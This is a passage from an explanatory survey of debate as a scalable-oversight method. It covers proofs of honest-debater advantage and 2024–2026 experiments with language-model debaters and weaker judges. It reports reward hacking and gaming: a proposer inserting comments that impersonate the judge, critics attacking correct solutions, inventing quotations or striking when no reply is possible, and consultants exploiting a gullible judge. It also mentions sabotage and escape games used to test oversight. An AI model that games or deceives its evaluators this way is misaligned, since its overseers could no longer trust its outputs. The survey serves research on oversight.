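3. The debaters add the numbers and drop the whole part, which turns 1.43 into 0.43.
4. Because 0.43 is below 0.75, the answer at this step is yes.
5. Bob can accept the step or stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

If Bob disputes Alice's probability, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with her figure. If Bob never objects, the last step decides the debate.

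If one debater picked the numbers alone, they could get whichever answer suited them. When each debater picks a number and the two are added, the result is fair as long as one of them picks at random. Whatever Bob's number is, adding a random number to it gives a result that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The choices must also be secret. If Alice saw Bob's 0.81 first, she could choose 0.30 to get a yes or 0.10 to get a no. Randomness from an outside source also works, and the team used it when they checked the main theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

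One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, people look at that study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

### Small errors and large samples

The judge can only estimate a probability from a sample, so Alice can slightly misstate each probability without getting caught. Over thousands of steps, these small errors could change the result. The theorem therefore covers only K-Lipschitz procedures, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times δ.

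Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the share of people who answer yes to a question with whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If 1,000 people go from being certain to answer no to each having a 0.1% chance of answering yes, the expected share of yeses rises only from 0 to 0.1%, but the chance of an odd number of yeses rises from 0 to about 43%. They argue that a result this sensitive to small changes wouldn't mean much even if people answered every question themselves.

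Under these conditions, Alice wins at least 60% of the time if her claim is true and she argues honestly. If her claim is false and Bob argues honestly, she wins at most 40% of the time, however much computing power she has. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 98%.

The number of human judgements is constant for a given K, but large. When K is 1, the proof has the judge reject Alice's figure if it appears to be off by a sixth of a percentage point or more. Measuring this takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question. If a procedure asks fewer questions than that, having people answer them all would take less work. The Lean version uses different constants. A practical system could use a rougher estimate, but then this proof wouldn't guarantee the result. The theorem is useful mainly for showing how the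 number of judgements grows, and it saves effort only if K² grows more slowly than T.

### What the guarantee assumes

The debaters have to predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more than AI systems can do, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The theorems also treat whatever people answer as correct. A random oracle allows for disagreement between people but not for mistakes that most of them share. If most readers misunderstand a double negative in clause 12, Alice has to predict their misunderstanding to win, instead of stating what the clause really means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this kind of bias as future work in their conference slides. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still described it as a weak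 point for debate.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The objection about ability is weaker here, because an honest debater who can carry out the full procedure has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will produce it.

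Chen and colleagues therefore propose doing without the opponent when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers changed. If the result would stay the same with 1% of the answers changed, the judge needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, at least in the version where the prover has limited computing power. They suggest making more tasks robust in this way by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But when one phrase in a bill hands over enormous power, a wrong answer about that phrase would change the result however many people answer each question, so an opponent who can find the phrase is still valuable.

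### The cost of writing everything out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring an argument that people could check from beginning to end. The honest debater has to produce all of it, though the judge reads very little. Even in the halving protocol, where Alice names only a few intermediate states, she has to work through the whole computation to know them. The circuit-checking protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* has the same imbalance.

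*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a model that writes software. In a debate that expands only the disputed points, a reviewer might claim that one function returns the wrong value. The argument could then narrow to which version of a library the company is running, which the judge could look up. If the debate couldn't focus on disputed points, the model would have to document all the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

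*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses the objection that AI systems will do things that can't be split into human-sized steps. It appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a version of that reasoning in human-sized steps should be only polynomially longer. But a polynomial increase can still be enormous. If n steps for the AI become n¹⁰⁰ steps for a person, ten steps become 10¹⁰⁰.

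The difference could also come from what a model learns in training. Suppose a model has read ten trillion words and learned a shortcut that answers a question in a few steps. If the only argument a person could check went through all the training data, writing it at a thousand words a second would take more than 300 years. The theorem would still apply, since the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, but the debate would take too long to run.

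### Expanding only the disputed step

The obvious way to save work is recursive debate. Alice writes a short argument in steps that only the AI systems understand, then expands only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose the short argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 steps that a human can understand to justify. The full argument would have a million steps, but Alice would write only 2,000. With five such levels, she would write about 5,000 steps instead of a quadrillion.

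This works only if Bob knows which step to dispute, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the AI systems' greater knowledge as another oracle, which can also answer "I don't know". If Alice makes up answers to 1,000 questions that neither debater can answer, Bob may have to work through the expansion of every step, a million steps in all, which eliminates the saving.

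The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. If her argument depends on where the prime factors of a huge number lie, Bob can multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy pretends to know and gets it wrong, Bob can prove the error because he chose the primes.

Bob can't always make a question like this. The post describes a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse. Nobody can produce a solved example without doing the hard work of solving the puzzle, so Bob would have no answer of his own to use against Alice.

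A reader raised another difficulty in the comments: the copy of Alice could simply answer "I don't know". The team conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the ones in her argument, and that they didn't know how to define that similarity usefully. They added that they had a different protocol with better properties "coming soon".

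## 2024 to 2026: making language-model debaters more persuasive

The 2018 proposal rested on the hope that rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to tell the truth convincingly. Researchers can test this by making debaters better at winning and checking whether judges' accuracy rises or falls.

The 2023 comparison between people and GPT-4 provided only suggestive evidence on this question. When both debaters are models, researchers can change how persuasive a debater is without changing anything else.

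### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden-evidence design and the QuALITY stories. Two copies of a model argued for the right and the wrong answer over three rounds, writing simultaneously. As in 2023, software marked the genuine quotations. Because model judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse, the study limited each debate or consultancy to 900 words in total.

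To make a debater more persuasive without retraining it, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version it predicted the judge would find most convincing. This is called best-of-N sampling, and the main comparisons used 16 versions. The second model wasn't given the story or the right answer.

| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
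|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The debaters and the model judge in the table were all GPT-4-Turbo, so the judge was weaker only because it couldn't read the story. When given the story, it scored 92.5%. The human results come from 21 judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant whether or not these judges could question the models, and questioning the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

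Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on about two thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was a strong debater. This is the result hoped for in the 2018 proposal, and the researchers call it weak evidence that debate produces truthful information under optimal play.

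### Persuasive consultants and a gullible judge

By contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The judge's accuracy with consultants was limited partly by its tendency to agree with them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If 50 of 100 consultants defend a wrong answer and the judge believes 90 of the 100, it believes at least 40 who are wrong, so it can be right at most 60 times. A judge in a debate can't agree with both sides,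 because accepting one debater's answer means rejecting the other's.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a more sceptical judge on people's verdicts from the two earlier experiments. They also trained the debaters, which one earlier attempt had done without a significant gain in accuracy. Their debater, the small open model Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters and then practised against itself.

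In each practice debate, one side writes two versions of its opening, then two versions of its second speech for each opening, which gives four complete debates. Suppose the judge's confidence in that side is 60% and 70% in the debates with the first opening, and 40% and 50% in those with the second. Each opening's score is the average, 65% for the first and 45% for the second, so training makes speeches like the first more likely. The score depends only on the judge's confidence, not on which answer is right.

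Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The gain in accuracy is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way convinced the judge more often, but the judge's accuracy did not change. The decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw with consultants may therefore have depended on their gullible judge, although the two experiments also used different models.

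After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches repeated their first. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed with it much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned to exploit the first judge, whereas much of what the debaters learned worked on both.

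### Did the replies matter?

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much an opponent's replies contribute by adding two more kinds of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

| Format | Judge accuracy |
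|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without any refutation, thus accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. The other two points may not come from refutation either, because only the debaters had trained against an opponent. The researchers also trained models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply, and judges were as accurate with these as with two-turn debates.

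In the earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was also no more accurate as a judge after six rounds of debate than after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate. The researchers chose three rounds so that the debaters could interact, even though accuracy was highest after one or two.

They also ran debates with quotations only, which the 2023 experiment with people had not done. The model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. This fits the April 2022 study with human judges.

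Persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, apparently by showing them better evidence. One good quotation can settle a question about a short story, so such questions may not need much refutation. These experiments are not evidence that judges follow a chain of objections to the false step, which is how debate works in the theorems.

### How far this is from an honest equilibrium

The 2018 claim concerns debaters at equilibrium. Best-of-N sampling only picks the most persuasive of the arguments a model was already likely to write. If the model produces a very effective trick once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples include it only about 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick more common each time it wins. Arnesen and colleagues changed the model's weights, but they used a small model and only two rounds of training, and they don't rule out that stronger debaters would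 discover obfuscated arguments.

Both experiments also assigned each debater an answer to defend. This measures how well the truth does against a particular lie, but it requires one debater to lie in every debate. In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie.

Defending the correct answer wins more often on average, but that doesn't make it the best choice on every question. The model judge in the table picked the wrong answer in 24% of debates. On those questions, a debater trying to win would defend the wrong answer if it could choose its side and predict the judge perfectly.

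Assigning the answers also ensures that one debater defends the right one. Before their debater's practice debates, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. On the remaining questions, judges still found the right answer in 65.7% of debates, because the rules required one copy of the model to argue for it. If both copies had chosen freely, they might have agreed on the wrong answer. Training should correct this, since a copy that switched to the right answer could start winning, but the experiment didn't test whether training would do so.

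Michael, a co-author of the training experiment, said in October 2024 that the results showed supervisors becoming more accurate, but that the aim is to train more accurate models. When asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate, he said developers would have to rely on the opposing debater to point out manipulation, and could tell judges to accept arguments only from debaters who follow agreed rules.

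### When the model chooses its own answer

By 2026 several groups had moved closer to the intended use of debate by running experiments in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. The proposer can give any answer, and researchers measure how often its answers are correct.

Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model as judge. They had tried letting both debaters propose solutions, but the two often gave essentially the same one and argued about trivial details. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended above that of a model trained without a critic, but below that of a model trained with the answer key.

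Meanwhile, the judge got much worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions. Training compares different attempts at the same problem, so if the judge accepts 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the incorrect ones, correct attempts still earn more reward than the average attempt and become more common. The proposer stops improving this way if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything. The published curves come from a single training run per condition, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than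 into those for the comparison.

This design lets the proposer argue for a correct solution, but when the solution is correct, it rewards the critic for misleading the judge, because the critic has no other way to win.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on harder problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward instead of a person. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes rather than getting better at the task. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. If 6 of 8 sampled verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

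Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less reliable. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though its reward kept rising.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability may matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

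These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. Wells and colleagues let critics write up to 768 tokens, several times as much, which may be one reason those critics did more damage. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still called preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

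The reward affected the players' behaviour more than their instructions did. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward also encouraged honesty. A proposer told to give wrong answers did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model whose dishonesty came from training might be harder to correct.

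Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training to check for the training cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018. Both players improved early, their results were fairly stable after about 40% of training, and there were no clear cycles. This suggests that training settled, though a stable pair of players may still be far from optimal.

A reply from the proposer made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate under this weaker judge as it had been under the standard judge without a reply. In those debates, however, the critic invented quotations and the proposer answered in capital letters.

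It is unclear how much the critic needs training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-N sampling to both solutions and critiques. A model wrote 50 critiques for each of 50 solutions to a problem, which let the researchers find the critique that hurt each solution most and the solution that best survived such critiques. On coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic prevented this drop. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones brought no significant further gain.

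Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both results can be right, because an ordinary critic may be good enough until a proposer has trained long enough to learn to get past it. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that sampling can't reveal tricks a model learns on one question and reuses on others. They tested only 28 questions in their main analysis.

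### Rewarding critics for being right

A critic can be rewarded for matching expert judgments instead of for defeating the proposer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to find flaws in them. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found in each proof and gave its own score, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

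That left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0 because of a mistake in line 12, a verifier that gave it 0 for an imaginary mistake in line 3 would still get full marks. The researchers therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged problems existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward was then its accuracy score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so it could get no reward for a correct score if it had invented the flaw.

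The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

This resembles debate in that one model criticises another's criticism. Shao and colleagues also rely on an assumption behind debate, that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, they used this assumption to replace the mathematicians with the two models. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any problems it reported. A proof passed if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the problems, and failed if it confirmed enough of the harshest reports.

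But the method isn't a zero-sum game, because a verifier that sees a correct proof does best by approving it, whereas the critics in the debate experiments had to attack. The incentive to be honest comes from the mathematicians' scores, so somebody has to be able to judge proofs and criticisms at the outset, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can. The method provides good evidence that training can reduce spurious criticism, but little evidence about whether two opponents rewarded only for winning would become honest.

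### Persuasion without an opponent

Most people who talk to a persuasive AI have no second AI arguing the other side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a political position before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person arguing for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

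The human debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the AI's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners therefore couldn't be relied on to notice falsehoods on their own. The study doesn't show whether AI made their opinions less accurate, because the political positions had no agreed right answer.

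The closest parallel in the debate experiments is consultancy, where more persuasive consultants never made judges significantly more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate. An equally able opponent could point out false claims, but AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and answering them all would take a long time. The 2018 rule that a debater loses if any one of their claims is refuted would help only if judges applied it.

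Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both limited the length of each turn, which makes it harder for a debater to win by saying more. The limits also constrain honest debaters. A critic with 150 words can point out a skipped step in a proof, but may not have room to explain a subtle error to a judge who doesn't already understand the subject.

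## 2024 to 2026: weaker models judging stronger ones

Most of the experiments with persuasive debaters gave the judge a disadvantage that a few quotations could overcome. A judge that has read the whole question and still can't solve it needs an argument it can follow. By 2024 there were enough language models of different strengths to test this case, with a strong model debating and a weak one judging.

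### Nine tasks, with and without hidden evidence

In July 2024 Kenton and colleagues published a test of debate on nine sets of questions. Earlier work had relied mainly on the QuALITY stories. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, in turns of about 150 words. The judge was one of four models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

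In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, everyone saw the same material. In one logic task, the judge had to decide from some rules about cats whether a cat named Fae is herbivorous. Other tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge, advanced science and questions with images.

Debate beat consultancy with both hidden and visible evidence. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, leaving out the image questions.

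| Judge | Hidden evidence | Visible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference there (p = 0.11). On the hidden-evidence tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article.

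Kenton and colleagues draw their conclusion about visible evidence from the two middle rows, which show a small benefit or none. They set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was as capable as the debaters, which is reasonable in a study of weaker judges. They also set aside Gemma 7B as probably too weak to learn much from a debate, which is harder to justify because a person overseeing a far more capable system might have the same difficulty. The one positive result (p = 0.037) is also weak, because if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent comparisons would reach a p-value that low about 14% of the time.

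The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues had listed a judge's inability to follow the debate as one of the problems in 2018. The other twelve came from a test of common misconceptions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous.

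Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to ignore better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that models are trained mostly to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates, so training them as judges might help.

More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mostly when the evidence was hidden. The effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found with stories.

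### A consultant who chooses a side

Debate's wins over consultancy mean less if consultancy is a weak rival, and *Open consultancy* (Roger, March 2024) argued that it is. Nobody would ask for advice the way a judge does in ordinary consultancy. It is like asking a dermatologist whether to have a mole removed when a coin toss has decided whether the dermatologist must argue for yes or for no.

Roger would instead use open consultancy, train the expert to be as convincing as possible, and accept the answer it chooses. This could work even with an expert that tends to mislead, as long as true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. An expert that defended a false answer would then be less convincing and receive less reward.

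Roger also argues that this can outperform debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose arguments for the right answer score 0.1 on average for convincingness and arguments for the wrong answer score −0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who compares one argument from each side picks the right answer about 56% of the time. A consultant trained on many such questions would learn that the right answer earns more on average and would choose it every time. The example assumes that the consultant can't predict the variation and that seeing both arguments side by side doesn't help the judge.

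A researcher behind the earlier debate experiments replied that the coin toss made measurement easier. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing. When the consultant is right only half the time, any accuracy above 50% must come from what the judge learned. The researcher added that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers. Roger accepted the coin toss as a way to study how debate works, but not as a test of the best way to use an untrusted expert.

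Another commenter doubted that truth has any advantage when nobody argues back. An expert could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a layperson who saw only one might accept it. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

Kenton and colleagues analysed the consultancies in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of questions with hidden evidence, 84% of text questions with visible evidence and 71% of image questions. Judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right.

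In the debates used for comparison, one debater defended its own preferred answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected wrong answers much more often than in open consultancy, but accepted right answers slightly less often. Because the preferred answer was usually right, judges were no more accurate overall, and on the hidden-evidence tasks they were less accurate.

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which method is better for training. In a made-up example, a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. With consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. With debate, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

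| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Consultancy gives slightly higher accuracy here, but it rewards the model as much for mistakes as for correct answers, so it lacks the incentive to improve that debate provides. Roger's objection therefore applies to comparisons with a consultant who must defend a randomly assigned answer, but the results for open consultancy suggest that debate still has an advantage as a source of rewards.

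Roger expected training to give open consultancy an advantage. He put a 70% probability on a trained open consultant beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY stories, and 50% on the same result for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Kenton and colleagues didn't train their consultants in this study, so his forecast remains unresolved.

### Extrapolating to a larger gap

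Both the judge and the debaters will change as AI improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well oversight works at different gaps in ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. The models' general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

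The researchers had models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight. One was debate, in which the judge oversees the debaters and wins by picking the right answer. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for sabotage hidden in code, and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

Judges with higher general ratings did better on three of the four sets of debate questions and hardly better on the fourth, though each set had only 20 questions. Debaters with higher ratings were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, since a gain in skill helps both the honest and the dishonest debater. In the search for sabotaged code, by contrast, better models gained more as saboteurs than as inspectors.

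Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the most capable system is 400 points above the first overseer. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks another. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of two checks that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 81% of the time.

At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, far above Mafia (13.5%), sabotaged code (10.0%) and the escape simulation (9.4%). But a judge who guesses at random picks the right debater 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated success rate for debate falls as the gap grows and levels off at about 50%, so by 400 points debate gives the judge almost no help.

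The 400-point figure is also an extrapolation. The models in the study had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a gap of only 274 points, and the estimate assumes that the straight lines fitted to them continue beyond that range. The figure is a reason to doubt that success with a small gap will carry over to a large one, but the study did not test a 400-point gap.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested debate with visible evidence against open consultancy. As in the training experiments, a proposer and a critic argue about a solution before a weaker judge, but this critic can agree with a solution it finds correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

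The problems were 976 programming-contest questions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong.

They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. For incorrect solutions, find the share of the judge's rejections that were justified (precision) and the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejected (recall).
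2. Combine these into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low.
3. Do the same for correct solutions and average the two F1 scores.

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves every solution. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is about 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41.

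The models came from Alibaba (Qwen), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude Opus). The solve rates below show how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% and 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
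| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two, though a gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected. In those three pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more correct ones. This is useful for training, because approving an incorrect solution rewards the model for a mistake.

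The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. Under the original ones, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and work through an example before deciding. With a simpler version, the gain for the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. It fell because the judge's macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while debate did no worse. The sceptical instructions had been making the judge reject correct solutions when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for that pairing, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points. They didn't try the simpler instructions on the ARC-AGI-2 pairings, so those gains might shrink too.

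The researchers also checked whether the critic helped only because it gave the judge more to read. On the programming problems, they added a second consultant with its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, a second consultant accounted for most of the gain, but there the two consultants defended opposite answers.

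### Why the critic helped some judges

Differences in problem-solving ability don't explain which judges benefited. Of the three programming pairings, only the one with the smallest difference gained. Elasky and colleagues propose instead that debate helps when two conditions hold.

- The critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
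- The judge checks what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

The critic clearly outperformed the judge in the three successful pairings. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so it could not help either judge much.

To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed explanations for correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

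| Judge | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing did less checking once a critic was present. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, a judge that checks will trace what the program does with that input, while a judge that doesn't will weigh the critic's disagreement against the proposer's confidence.

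Another experiment supports the claim about the critic's advantage. The researchers had the larger Qwen model judge the existing transcripts from the first pairing, so that the judge was as capable as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 69 to 81 with consultancy but stayed at about 84 with debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Even a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. They also considered other explanations, such as the difference between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them, before settling on one that fitted. Because both parts of the condition held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, the results can't show whether both are necessary.

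It isn't obvious how to make a judge check more carefully. The sceptical instructions required the first pairing's judge to work through an example, but its verdicts after debate were no worse without them. Kenton and colleagues had also found that step-by-step reasoning didn't help judges.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic against the judge before using debate on a new kind of task. This requires knowing which solutions are correct. That is easy for programming problems, but there may be no known correct answer for a research proposal or a long-term plan, where supervision is hardest.

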